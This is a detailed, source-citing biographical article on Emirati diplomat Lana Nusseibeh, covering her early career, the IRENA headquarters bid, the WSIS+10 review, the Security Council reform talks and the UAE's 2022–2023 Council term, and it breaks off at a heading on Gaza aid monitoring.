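# Lana Nusseibeh: career of an Emirati diplomat and minister

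## Education and work before the UN post, to 2013

Lana Zaki Nusseibeh, born in Abu Dhabi in 1978, is a diplomat and minister from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). She represented her country at the United Nations in New York from September 2013 to April 2024, the first woman to do so, and led its delegation when it sat on the Security Council in 2022 and 2023. She became an assistant minister at the foreign ministry in 2021 and a Minister of State in September 2025. In October 2026 the UAE nominated her to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. The contest was still undecided after the Security Council's tenth informal ballot on 30 November. Geo News, in *Lana Nusseibeh* (2026), describes her father, Zaki Nusseibeh, as adviser and interpreter to the UAE's founding president, Sheikh Zayed, and later a minister of state.

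A Permanent Representative is a country's ambassador to the United Nations, who heads its mission there and speaks, negotiates and votes on its government's instructions. All member states sit in the General Assembly, but the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, has only 15 members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A Council resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The veto also applies to the choice of a Secretary-General, so any one of the five can block a candidate.

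A Minister of State in the UAE belongs to the cabinet but usually does not head a ministry. Nusseibeh held the title at the foreign ministry, under the foreign minister.

### Education

Nusseibeh studied history at Queens' College, Cambridge. In 2003 she completed a master's degree with distinction in Israeli and Jewish diaspora studies at SOAS, the University of London's School of Oriental and African Studies. Her thesis was on the political and ideological ties between the Christian Right in the United States and Israel, according to the blog post *UAE names 1st woman delegate to UN* (michcafe, 2013). The post gives the most detail on her early career, but it names no source, and parts of it use the present tense for a job she had already left, as if copied from an older CV.

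Nusseibeh's Cambridge MA in history, which many profiles list as a second master's degree, almost certainly followed from her BA rather than a separate course. Cambridge confers the MA on its BA graduates some years after they first enrol, without further study or examination. Her official biography, the United Nations' *H.E. Ambassador Lana Nusseibeh*, uses "MA (Cantab)", the usual form for that degree. The dates also fit, since she left school in 1997 and was working in Paris in 2000, which is just long enough for a three-year BA. The one hint to the contrary is a reference by michcafe to her "second MA thesis" at SOAS, but none of the biographies gives a subject or a year for a first one.

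### Research jobs and the 2006 election

Her first listed job was as a consultant for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in Paris from 2000 to 2001. The biographies do not describe her duties there. She also worked in Britain for the Council for the Advancement of Arab-British Understanding, a lobbying group, where she wrote briefs for members of parliament on British policy in the Middle East.

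From 2004 to 2006 she was an analyst in the security and terrorism programme of the Gulf Research Center, a think tank in Dubai. According to michcafe, she edited a quarterly bulletin on security and terrorism in English and Arabic, and worked on a project, launched in December 2004, to make the Gulf a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. She also wrote newspaper articles, including one in 2005 titled "Iran has Bush to thank for its growing power" and another on ways to defuse the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. She, Mustafa Alani and Farida Al Ajamy published a book on the counter-terrorism laws and treaties of the Gulf states.

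She entered government in August 2006, at the ministry of state for Federal National Council affairs, which Anwar Gargash ran as a Minister of State with his own department. The ministry handles the government's dealings with the Federal National Council, the UAE's 40-member consultative assembly. Her official biography gives her a single title there, Director of Research and Communications. According to the blog, she began as director of communications, handling the media strategy for the country's first national elections in December 2006, and from August 2007 set up and ran a research unit. The two accounts are consistent if the single title covers both jobs.

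The elections were limited. Until then the rulers of the seven emirates had appointed all 40 members of the Federal National Council. According to *Federal National Council Elections 2006*, from the UAE Ministry of State for Federal National Council Affairs, an electoral college in each emirate now chose half of that emirate's members and the ruler appointed the rest. Each college needed at least 100 people for every seat the emirate held, or 4,000 nationwide, and the colleges had 6,595 in total. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, notes that the rulers selected this electorate and that political parties are banned.

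Communications therefore meant explaining a new procedure to a small, hand-picked group of voters and presenting it to the foreign press. Gargash, who also chaired the election committee, was holding seminars on the rules for local election officials that September, Zawya reported in *Seminar part of the electoral education program on election process, regulations* (2006). The message did not reach everyone. "We didn't really know what the FNC was," one voter later told The National, an Abu Dhabi daily, in *2006*, its look back at the election. Gargash conceded six years after the election that the problem persisted.

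According to accounts based on the UAE's 2026 nomination letter, Nusseibeh had a leading role in organising the election and mobilising women to vote. According to older sources, she had a smaller role, writing position statements for government spokespeople and managing media relations. Women could stand for the first time, and one, Amal Al Qubaisi, won a seat. The rulers appointed eight more women. In 2009 Nusseibeh and the researcher May Al Dabbagh published a study of women in parliament and politics in the UAE.

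After the election, her work widened to include advising Gargash on labour, human rights, human trafficking, education and women's political participation, according to The Washington Diplomat's *Her Excellency Lana Nusseibeh*. Gargash also became minister of state for foreign affairs and chaired the national committee against human trafficking. She often travelled abroad in his delegations. Her next posts were all at the foreign ministry.

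### The bid for the renewable energy agency

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) was founded in Bonn in January 2009 to promote renewable energy around the world. Germany offered Bonn as the site of the agency's headquarters, Austria offered Vienna, and Denmark was also a candidate for a time. The UAE, one of the world's larger oil exporters, proposed Abu Dhabi. Adnan Amin, later the agency's director general, recalled in The National's *Irena's home in Abu Dhabi a 'diplomatic triumph'* that the bid came "out of the blue" and that nobody took it very seriously at first.

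Nusseibeh headed the foreign ministry's task force for the campaign, a small team of diplomats and experts. It worked with Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, which was planning a carbon-neutral city outside the capital and offered to house the agency there. Some accounts date her part to 2008, but her own recollection fits the first half of 2009 better. "My team and the Masdar team didn't sleep for six months," she told The National in 2013 (*'Sheikh Abdullah's drive won us Irena', says team behind the lobby*). Preparations may have begun before the agency formally existed.

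By her account, the task force lobbied governments constantly by phone, by email and in person, while the foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, ran the campaign from his plane. Each member state had one vote, so small countries mattered as much as large ones. Sheikh Abdullah and another minister, Reem Al Hashimy, toured the Pacific island states, which have the most to lose from climate change. He said he and other ministers had visited 90 countries in the last two months. The team argued that a third of the world's population lived within a four-hour flight of Abu Dhabi, and that it would be "revolutionary" for an oil economy to help set up a renewable energy agency.

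Nusseibeh also said that the UAE had "no economic or political agenda". That is hard to reconcile with the same newspaper's report when the bid succeeded. The National's *UAE to house Irena headquarters* reported that the government expected the win to raise the country's profile and had said the agency would help Masdar to develop.

Money mattered too. The UAE promised to cover the headquarters' costs and offered rent-free offices. Germany was prepared to spend 8 million euros a year, about half the Emirati offer, according to a *Der Spiegel* report cited in DW's *UAE on top* (2009). The campaign also had a promotional video played on the televisions in delegates' hotel rooms.

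The agency's signatories made the decision on 29 June 2009 at a meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Denmark had dropped out earlier that month, and officials told Recharge, a trade publication on renewable energy, that only Bonn and Abu Dhabi had serious support. Germany and Austria withdrew shortly before the ballot, and no vote was held. In return, Bonn received a centre for technology and innovation and Vienna a liaison office.

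Accounts differ on who arranged this. A spokesman for the German environment ministry said that Germany had proposed the compromise the night before, to avoid a split between rich and poor countries. A leaked American cable, US Embassy Cairo's *U.S. BROKERS IRENA HEADQUARTERS AGREEMENT* (2009), credits the American delegation. They may both be right, since Germany could have proposed the compromise and the Americans secured agreement to it, though the embassy had reason to play up its own side's part. According to the cable, the UAE insisted that the Bonn and Vienna offices belong to the agency, not to the German and Austrian governments, and that the two countries pay for them on top of their normal contributions.

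Sheikh Abdullah said Abu Dhabi could count on between 92 and 101 of the 136 members. Nobody can check the figure because there was no ballot, but his rivals' decision to withdraw suggests they expected to lose. The meeting chose only an interim seat, as IRENA's *Abu Dhabi* records, because the agency's founding treaty was not yet in force. The headquarters has stayed in Abu Dhabi.

The UN Environment Programme has had its headquarters in Nairobi since the 1970s, so Emirati reports were wrong to call the agency the first major international organisation based in a developing country. Winning the bid was still unusual for a state that had never tried anything on this scale, and it drew criticism. The campaign group Oil Change International objected in *A nuclear tainted and oil soaked renewable energy agency* that a leading oil and gas producer had a vested interest in controlling such a body.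 It also pointed out that France, which had recently signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the UAE, had backed the bid.

Accounts differ on how much Nusseibeh contributed to the success. Later profiles describe her as leading the campaign. The Washington Diplomat wrote only that she "contributed to" the effort as head of the task force. The Emirati commentator Al Qassemi, who watched the team present its case to a visiting president before the vote, named Sultan Al Jaber, the chief executive of Masdar, as its leader. Amin and Nusseibeh herself both credited Sheikh Abdullah. Most likely, she ran the foreign ministry's daily lobbying while ministers made the decisive visits and Masdar supplied the substance of the offer. The campaign was also her first substantial work on technology policy, a field she returned to at the UN.

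### Policy planning and envoy posts, 2009 to 2013

In 2009 Nusseibeh set up the foreign ministry's Policy Planning Department and became its first director. Staff in such departments study where events may be heading and suggest how the government should respond. The department's early years coincided with the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010, and the war in Syria that followed. She sat on the ministry's special committee on Syria and on a joint ministerial taskforce with Britain.

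She took on two further roles alongside her work at the department, one of them as co-special envoy to Afghanistan and Pakistan. The United States had created a similar post in 2009, and many governments with troops, aid or other interests in Afghanistan then named envoys, who met regularly to coordinate policy. Her official biographies do not name the other Emirati envoy or describe what the two of them did.

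The biographies also differ on the dates of the post and her title. An earlier version of the United Nations' *H.E. Ambassador Lana Nusseibeh* dates the post from 2010 to 2012, whereas the later version ends it in 2011. The change looks like a correction, and most accounts since then have used the revised dates. Al Amir, in *Meet Lana Zaki Nusseibeh, UAE's new Minister of State*, calls her "Special Envoy" without mentioning that she shared the job.

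In 2011 she was also deputy sherpa for the Cannes summit of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. A sherpa negotiates a summit's agenda and final text on a leader's behalf before the leaders meet, and the deputy does much of the detailed work. The UAE, which is not a G20 member, attended as a guest because it chaired the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies.

The sources are less clear about when she left policy planning. According to her official biography, she directed the department for three years, which would take her to 2012. But The National still called her its director in mid-2013, and her successor, Mohamed Abushahab, started in 2013, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of United Arab Emirates Presents Credentials*, issued when he also succeeded her in New York. She probably stayed until she moved to New York herself.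 She took the oath as ambassador on 1 August 2013, and the UN's notice of her credentials, *New Permanent Representative of United Arab Emirates Presents Credentials* (2013), is dated 18 September.

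## UAE ambassador to the UN, 2013 to 2021

Nusseibeh succeeded Ahmed Al-Jarman as the UAE's ambassador to the UN in September 2013, becoming the first woman in the post, and presented her credentials to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon (Khaleej Times, *Nusseibeh is UAE's first female Permanent Representative to UN*, 2013). The Washington Diplomat listed security, disarmament, human rights, women's empowerment and sustainable development as the main subjects of her work there.

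UN ambassadors also work for the membership as a whole, such as by chairing a board or running a negotiation. The President of the General Assembly, whom the member states elect each year, fills many of these posts, often pairing an ambassador from a richer country with one from a developing country. Both must set aside their own government's position while they do the job. Nusseibeh's first large assignment of this kind, in 2015, was about the internet.

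### The WSIS+10 review

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. It set goals for spreading digital technology at a time when about 12 per cent of the world's population was online. Governments at Tunis asked the General Assembly to review progress after ten years, and the review became known as WSIS+10.

On 1 June 2015 the Assembly's president, Sam Kutesa, appointed Nusseibeh and Latvia's ambassador, Jānis Mažeiks, as co-facilitators. Co-facilitators consult governments and outside groups, write the drafts, chair the negotiating sessions and look for wording that nobody will block, but they cannot decide anything themselves. Nusseibeh kept expectations low, saying in July that the next six months would "of course not resolve all the issues", according to her mission's release *UN moves to next stage of ICT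 agenda under UAE co-leadership* (United Nations, 2015).

Digital Watch's *The WSIS+10 Process* lists the rounds of drafting by date. More than 60 governments, companies and other groups submitted views in August. The co-facilitators turned these into an informal paper in September and a first full draft, the "zero draft", on 9 October. Two more drafts followed, on 4 November and 7 December. Daniel Sepulveda, a US State Department official, wrote in CircleID's *Negotiating the WSIS+10 and the Future of the Internet* (2015) that the negotiators reached agreement at 3 a.m. on 12 December. The Assembly adopted the text four days later without a vote.

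Accounts differ on how open the process was. According to her mission's report on the talks, *UAE & Latvia Steer Major UN Process On Future Of ICT* (United Nations, 2016), the co-facilitators stressed an inclusive approach throughout and travelled to Brazil in November to hear from companies, academics and campaigners at the Internet Governance Forum. Global Partners Digital's *Advocacy Bytes* (2024), a case study based on participants' experience, reports that many groups could not afford to travel to New York, where both official consultations took place. Campaigners recalled that they won a third round of comments and a say in choosing speakers for the final meeting only after putting pressure on the co-facilitators and UN officials. The two accounts are compatible, since Nusseibeh and Mažeiks started with a narrow process and later widened it.

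#### Who should govern the internet

The hardest dispute was over the role of governments. Under the "multistakeholder" model, governments share decisions about the internet with companies, engineers and civil society. ICANN, the non-profit body in California that coordinates domain names and internet addresses, works roughly this way. Under the "multilateral" model, states decide among themselves, as they do in most of the UN. Access Now's *Human rights central to new WSIS agreement at U.N.* placed Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Cuba in the camp that wanted more state control, and the European Union, the United States, Canada and Australia in the other.

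Many countries took positions between them. Brazil wanted both models side by side. Ermert (2015), in *WSIS+10*, reported from the final meeting that a French official argued that "only the state can defend the public interests", while his German counterpart warned against control by any single group.

The negotiators settled the matter by keeping the ambiguity of 2005. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016) describes the management of the internet as both multilateral and multistakeholder. In it, governments recognised that the private sector leads the internet's day-to-day operation, but gave themselves the leading role in cybersecurity where national security is at stake. They also extended the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that debates policy and takes no binding decisions, for ten years rather than the five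 some had proposed.

The Assembly asked for a new working group on "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from Tunis that each side had interpreted differently for a decade. Grigsby (2015), in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, predicted "another exercise in futility", and the group did break up in early 2018 without agreed recommendations.

China tried and failed to add a statement that authority over internet policy is "the sovereign right of states". World leaders had accepted the same words in 2005, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2015) noted. China lost less than it seemed to, because the outcome document refers to the paragraph of the 2005 Tunis text that contains the phrase. That may be partly why a Chinese negotiator could call the result "in China's interest" (Washington Examiner, *China praises U.N. statement on Internet governance*) while American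 officials also declared success.

#### Security, rights and access

Some governments wanted the review to start work on cybersecurity and cybercrime treaties. The United States and its allies resisted, and the final text contains no such commitment. The Assembly later adopted a convention on cybercrime in 2024.

On human rights, governments agreed that people must have the same rights online as offline. Two years after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance, they also called on all states to review their surveillance laws and practices, and asked for better protection of journalists. Campaigners considered the separate section on human rights their main success. Governments ignored Access Now's request for a right to use encryption and anonymity tools. Access Now had also asked for a reference to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all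 traffic equally. The zero draft mentioned it, but the final version has only a vaguer line on the "open Internet".

The document's figures on access show that the world was far from the Tunis goals. Only about 43 per cent of people were online. In developing countries 34 per cent of households had internet access, against more than 80 per cent in developed ones, and an estimated 80 per cent of online content was in just ten languages. Governments promised to strive for universal, affordable access and called for equal numbers of men and women online by 2020, but the world missed that target. They set up no new fund to pay for this, and noted "with concern" the difficulties of the Digital Solidarity Fund, a voluntary scheme they had welcomed at Tunis.

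Nusseibeh called her country "in many ways an example of what the WSIS process aims to achieve". This was fair on access, since almost everyone in the UAE had a mobile phone and an internet connection, but much less fair on rights. The UAE blocked many internet calling services at the time, and under its 2012 cybercrime law people could go to prison for criticising its rulers online.

The outcome document does not mention artificial intelligence. The nearest reference is to "big data", which it lists with smartphones, cloud computing and social media among technologies that had matured since 2005. Few governments then treated AI as a general policy question, although diplomats in Geneva had begun discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. On 15 December, Nusseibeh moderated a panel on innovation with Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla and Fadi Chehadé of ICANN.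 The review gave her experience of internet policy and the people who make it, but not of negotiating rules for AI.

The co-facilitators needed skill to bring 193 states to consensus in half a year on a subject that had divided them for ten years. Digital Watch (2015), a digital policy observatory in Geneva, called the negotiation a "diplomatic sprint", and Sepulveda praised the pair as talented. But the substance was mostly old, and the document is not legally binding. Grigsby, a sceptic at the Council on Foreign Relations, was relieved mainly that it contained nothing "particularly offensive". At the next review, in December 2025, governments again argued over the role of states and over money, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*.

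### Revitalising the General Assembly

Her next assignment was to co-chair a working group on the "revitalization" of the General Assembly, a long-running effort to make the Assembly more effective and give it more weight beside the Security Council. The Assembly's new president, Peter Thomson, appointed her and Vladimir Drobnjak of Croatia on 24 October 2016. His letter (Thomson, 2016) covers only the 71st session, which ended in September 2017, so biographies that date the role to 2016 and 2017 are describing a single term.

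The group met from February to April 2017. One of its tasks was to assess how the UN had chosen António Guterres as Secretary-General the year before. For the first time, governments had nominated candidates publicly and the candidates had answered questions in open meetings. In *Opening Remarks at the First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2017), Nusseibeh credited two earlier resolutions with making the process "inclusive and transparent" and asked members to look for further improvements. Drobnjak and Namibia's ambassador, Wilfried Emvula, had steered those resolutions through before she joined. She later became a candidate under the rules the group reviewed.

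The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2017), without a vote on 8 September 2017. It made small, practical changes. States could hand out only a single page about their candidates in the hall on election day, according to Security Council Report's *A/RES/71/323*. The resolution also created a yearly dialogue between diplomatic missions and UN staff, and the working group began to webcast its debates. Colombia's ambassador took over from Nusseibeh for the next session.

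### The UN Women board

In 2017 Nusseibeh was also President of the Executive Board of UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality. The board's 41 member states approve the agency's plans and budget and supervise its work. They choose a president for one year, and the post rotates among the UN's regional groups. The president chairs meetings and helps members agree on decisions, while the agency's executive director runs its programmes.

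The board's main business that year was UN Women's strategic plan for 2018 to 2021, which it endorsed in late summer. The plan covered women's political leadership, their incomes, violence against women, and their part in peacemaking and humanitarian work. The agency's staff wrote the plan and the board approved it by consensus, so it is hard to tell what Nusseibeh contributed.

From September 2017 the UAE also held one of the Assembly's 21 vice-presidencies, with Nusseibeh as its representative. Vice-presidents chair meetings when the president is away and sit on the committee that recommends the agenda.

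### The Security Council reform talks

Security Council reform was the most difficult subject she took on. The Council has grown only once, from 11 members to 15 in 1965, and most governments agree that it no longer reflects the world. They have discussed how to change it since the early 1990s, and since 2009 in a forum called the Intergovernmental Negotiations. Nusseibeh co-chaired this forum for three sessions in a row, with the ambassadors of Georgia, Luxembourg and Poland in turn.

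Her biographies disagree about when she began. The United Nations biography gives 2018, while Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid names Lana Nusseibeh and Saeed Al Hajeri* dates the role from 2017 to 2019. They probably differ because her first appointment came late in 2017 and the meetings started early the next year. The third appointment, made in 2019, ran into 2020, when the pandemic cut the session short.

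The talks covered the size of the Council, the kinds of seat, the veto, the share of each region, and the Council's relations with the Assembly. Several blocs held incompatible positions:

- Brazil, Germany, India and Japan sought permanent seats for themselves and for Africa, and would have put off the question of a veto for new members.
- A group that included Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea opposed any new permanent seats and proposed more elected ones, some with longer terms.
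- The African states asked for at least two permanent seats with a full veto, and for two more elected seats than they had.

These states also disagreed about whether to have a negotiating text. In most UN negotiations the chairs circulate a draft and delegations amend it line by line, as they did in the WSIS+10 review. India and its partners wanted to do the same here, with each proposal listing its supporters. Italy's group, along with China and Russia, replied that members first had to agree on principles. A text would show how much support each option had, and its backers could then seek a vote, in which they would need two-thirds of the membership, or 129 states. Without a text there was nothing to vote on, so the existing Council would stay in place, which suited states that preferred it to the proposed alternatives.

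The co-chairs could not force a decision, because the forum worked by general agreement. In 2018 and 2019 they issued papers that listed points of "commonality" and the questions still open. Most states, for example, could accept a Council of 21 to 27 members. But the papers did not attribute positions to countries, and nobody accepted them as a draft to negotiate from. At the end of each session the Assembly carried the talks over to the next.

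Even with an agreed text, enlarging the Council would have required amending the UN Charter, and two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members, must ratify any amendment. Other chairs before and after Nusseibeh met the same deadlock, so the failure is little guide to her ability. Two different Assembly presidents reappointed her, which suggests that governments found her an acceptable chair.

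### Friends of the Future of the UN

From 2015, Nusseibeh co-chaired the Friends of the Future of the UN with successive British ambassadors. Her UN biography describes it as a small group of Permanent Representatives who met regularly for briefings and "unscripted, substantive discussions" about the UN's future. Diplomats use such groups to test ideas without committing their governments. The group could not adopt UN decisions, and neither her UN biography nor her Dubai Media Office biography credits it with a particular reform or any work on technology.

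### The 2021 election to the Security Council

Before its election to the Security Council for 2022-2023, the UAE had served only one term, in 1986 and 1987. It campaigned for a second on promises to "advance inclusion, spur innovation, build resilience, and secure peace" (UAE Mission to the UN, *United Arab Emirates Elected to the United Nations Security Council for 2022-2023*, 2021). According to accounts based on the UAE's 2026 nomination letter, Nusseibeh led the campaign. By the time of the vote, she had also become an assistant minister.

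The UAE had no opponent. By informal custom, one of the Council's elected members is always an Arab state, and the seat alternates between Africa and Asia. Tunisia held it in 2020 and 2021, so it was Asia's turn, and the Asia-Pacific states put forward only the UAE. According to News Central's *Gabon, Ghana, Three Others Elected to UN Security Council* (2021), an unopposed candidate still needs votes from two-thirds of the states taking part. The UAE therefore needed at most 129 votes.

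The UAE won a seat on the UN Security Council on 11 June 2021 with 179 votes, according to UN News' *UN elects five new members to serve on the Security Council* (2021). Ghana received 185, Gabon 183, Brazil 181 and Albania 175. The ballot was secret, so there is no record of which states withheld their support. The UAE took its seat on 1 January 2022.

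## The Security Council term, 2022 and 2023

The UAE's two years on the Security Council coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the outbreak of war in Sudan, and the war in Gaza. The UAE's own role in Sudan is disputed. Nusseibeh led the delegation throughout, but ministers from Abu Dhabi represented the UAE at some meetings, and her deputy, Mohamed Abushahab, did so at others.

### The abstention on Ukraine

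On 25 February 2022, the day after Russian troops invaded Ukraine, the Council voted on a draft resolution by Albania and the United States to deplore Russia's aggression and tell Russia to withdraw all its forces immediately and unconditionally. Another 81 states co-sponsored the text, according to Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022). Eleven members voted in favour, Russia vetoed it, and China, India and the UAE abstained.

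Explaining her country's vote afterwards, Nusseibeh supported the draft's emphasis on international law and the UN Charter and said every state had a right to sovereignty and territorial integrity, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. But she called the result "a foregone conclusion", since Russia was certain to use its veto, and argued that channels for diplomacy had to stay open. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Cessation of Hostilities in Ukraine* (2022) used nearly the same words as she did about humanitarian aid and the laws of war. She was presenting a government position, though she may have helped form it.

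The drafters had already rejected this reasoning. Before the vote, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told members to vote yes if they believed in upholding the Charter, and no or abstain if they did not. Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, said future generations would see who had stood up for international law. Two days later the UAE abstained again, on a resolution to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, which passed because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions.

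On 28 February the Council renewed its sanctions on the Houthis, the armed movement fighting Yemen's government and a Saudi-led coalition that included the UAE, and for the first time labelled the whole group as terrorist. The UAE had wanted this badly, as a Houthi missile attack had killed three people near Abu Dhabi's airport on 17 January. Some diplomats suspected that Russia had backed the sanctions resolution in return for the UAE's abstention on Ukraine, according to *After Abstaining on a Vote Condemning Russia's Invasion* (2022), an interview with Nusseibeh by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN.

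"The UAE doesn't engage in vote exchanges," she replied. She said the Yemen decision rested on evidence from the UN's own experts, and complained that nobody was asking the countries that voted for the Ukraine draft what they had received in return. The dates fit a trade, but PassBlue's only evidence for one was the diplomats' suspicion. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London think tank, offered an explanation that didn't involve a deal, saying the UAE had long balanced its security ties with the United States against its trade with China and its energy relationship with Russia.

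The UAE did not abstain in every UN vote on Ukraine. In early March 2022 it voted for a Human Rights Council resolution in Geneva, which passed by 32 votes to 2 with 13 abstentions, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UAE's vote on human rights situation in Ukraine* (2022).

### The presidency of March 2022

The Council presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, so Russia handed it to the UAE on 1 March 2022, less than a week after invading Ukraine. The president draws up the month's programme, chairs the meetings and speaks to the press, but has no extra vote. Most presidents also arrange a few meetings on themes they choose.

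For the UAE's presidency of the Council, Nusseibeh planned a meeting on cooperation between the UN and the Arab League and another on women, peace and security, focused on women's place in the economy. She told PassBlue that the UAE's commitment to dialogue would define its presidency, especially if Ukraine stayed on the agenda. She was then one of five women among the Council's 15 ambassadors. The others represented Britain, Ireland, Norway and the United States.

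She also had to explain how the UAE would handle Israel and the Palestinians. The UAE had established relations with Israel in 2020 under the US-brokered Abraham Accords. Nusseibeh said the Accords were separate from the peace process and had not affected her country's relationships on the Council. She said the UAE would continue to represent the Arab position there, in favour of a Palestinian state alongside Israel. Her account of the UAE's position was tested at the end of the term by the war in Gaza.

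### Afghan women and the UN

In early April 2023 the Taliban banned Afghan women from working for the UN in Afghanistan. The UAE and Japan were the Council's "penholders" on Afghanistan, meaning they drafted its resolutions on the country and ran the negotiations. Nusseibeh knew the subject from her time as co-special envoy.

Council members negotiate in private. The fullest outside account of these talks is *Afghanistan* (2023) by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation in New York, and it is often tentative about who wanted what. The penholders circulated a first draft on 10 April. For later versions they used the "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline the drafters set. France objected to the third draft, China and Russia to the fourth, and France, Britain and the United States to the fifth, and the sixth went to a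 vote.

All Council members were willing to send the Taliban a message about women. The main dispute was over Afghanistan's economy, particularly the central bank's foreign assets. The United States had frozen more than $7 billion of these assets after the Taliban took power, and China and Russia wanted the Council to call for their release. Western members objected each time the penholders strengthened the economic passages, and China and Russia objected each time the passages were weakened. In the final text, the Council only recognised a need to help the economy, "including through efforts to enable the use of assets" of the central bank.

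The language on the ban itself also changed. The first draft condemned it in the strongest terms and called it a breach of human rights law and of the UN's legal privileges. China suggested expressing only "deep concern", and China and Russia argued that the privileges did not cover local staff. The penholders kept the condemnation, dropped the reference to privileges, and wrote that the ban "undermines" human rights and humanitarian principles. The United States wanted the Council to "demand" that the Taliban reverse their restrictions on women, but the final text used the weaker "call".

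The Council unanimously adopted the text as resolution 2681 on 27 April. Speaking for both penholders before the vote, Nusseibeh said the world would not "sit by silently as women in Afghanistan are erased from society", according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in Afghanistan* (2023). More than 90 states had co-sponsored the resolution, including, by her government's count, over 28 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Their support made it harder for the Taliban to dismiss the resolution as Western.

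Britain commended the penholders' approach. Russia's ambassador blamed the West for what was missing from the resolution but acknowledged that the penholders had looked for compromises. China's delegate said the resolution "explicitly calls for" using the frozen assets to help Afghans. The agreed wording was weaker than that, and its ambiguity had helped to secure his vote.

### The presidency of June 2023 and the resolution on tolerance

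The UAE presided over the Council again in June 2023. At the end of the month, its foreign ministry counted seven resolutions and seven press statements or similar texts (*UAE Concludes Second UN Security Council Presidency with 7 Resolutions Adopted*, 2023). These totals are a poor measure of a presidency, because many Council decisions fall due on fixed dates and other members often draft them. The UAE and Britain did jointly initiate Resolution 2686, on tolerance and international peace and security.

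Nusseibeh introduced the theme at a press conference on 1 June. She said the Council had not consistently treated hate speech, racism and extremism as factors that make conflicts more likely and more severe. On 14 June the UAE held a high-level meeting on "human fraternity", a phrase from a 2019 declaration by Pope Francis and the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, one of Sunni Islam's leading authorities. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, chaired it. The Council voted on the resolution directly afterwards, and Nusseibeh spoke for the UAE.

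The negotiations had taken four weeks and were difficult, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on "The Values of Human Fraternity"* (2023). The main argument was over the UAE and Britain's use of "extremism" alone, where UN texts usually refer to "violent extremism". The two countries wanted governments to act before people turned to violence. Brazil, France, Malta, Switzerland and the United States feared that governments could use the broader term against peaceful critics. France and Switzerland blocked the draft twice. The UAE and Britain added a reference to freedom of expression and tied extremism more closely to conflict, but did not add "violent".

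They gave way on other points:

- They removed almost all the language on human fraternity. Some members found the term unclear or exclusive of women, and worried that it might imply support for the 2019 declaration's condemnation of abortion.
- They widened the text from religious intolerance to other kinds of discrimination, and strengthened its passages on women and human rights against opposition from China and Russia.
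- They had asked for a yearly report from the Secretary-General and settled for a single oral briefing within a year.

All 15 members voted in favour, but several expressed reservations. France called the text's view of extremism "potentially liberticide", or destructive of freedom. Malta said it would read "extremism" as violent extremism, and the United States said it would oppose any use of the resolution to justify repression, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2686 (2023)* (2023). *New UN Security Council Resolution on "Human Fraternity" Raises Human Rights Concerns*, published by the American law and policy site Just Security, also criticised the wording as broad and vague. The UAE's own cybercrime law strengthened these objections.

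The UAE called the resolution historic, saying it was the first in which the Council recognised that hate speech and extremism can help start and prolong conflicts. The Council had already condemned incitement to terrorism in 2001 and 2005, but the wider link to conflict was new. In the most practical provision, the Council asked UN peacekeeping and political missions to monitor hate speech, racism and acts of extremism that might affect peace.

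### The Gaza resolutions of December 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing more than 1,200 people, and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. On 6 December Secretary-General António Guterres invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring a threat to peace before the Council on his own initiative. The UAE, as the Council's Arab member, responded with a short draft resolution that would have demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire, the unconditional release of all hostages and respect for international law.

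In the vote on 8 December, thirteen members were in favour, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed the draft. Abushahab, not Nusseibeh, spoke for the UAE both before and after the vote, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2023). He said at least 97 states had co-sponsored the text in under 24 hours, and that after 18,000 deaths there was nothing left to do but demand an end to the war.

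The American delegate, Robert Wood, complained that the process was rushed and that nearly all his country's proposals had been ignored. He objected that the draft did not condemn Hamas or recognise Israel's right to defend itself. Britain abstained over the missing condemnation, and France also regretted the omission but voted in favour. Adding a condemnation might have won over Britain, but it would probably not have prevented the veto, since Wood also rejected the ceasefire itself as "not only unrealistic but dangerous", saying it would leave Hamas in control and able to attack again.

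On 12 December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 153 to 10, with 23 abstentions, to adopt a resolution based largely on the UAE's draft. Such resolutions are not binding.

By then the UAE was negotiating a second text, on humanitarian aid. It circulated a draft on the day of the veto. On 11 December it took representatives of 11 Council members and four incoming members to Rafah, on Egypt's border with Gaza, to see the difficulties of delivering aid. The United States did not take part. Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2023) describes the two weeks of bargaining that followed.

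#### Who would check the aid

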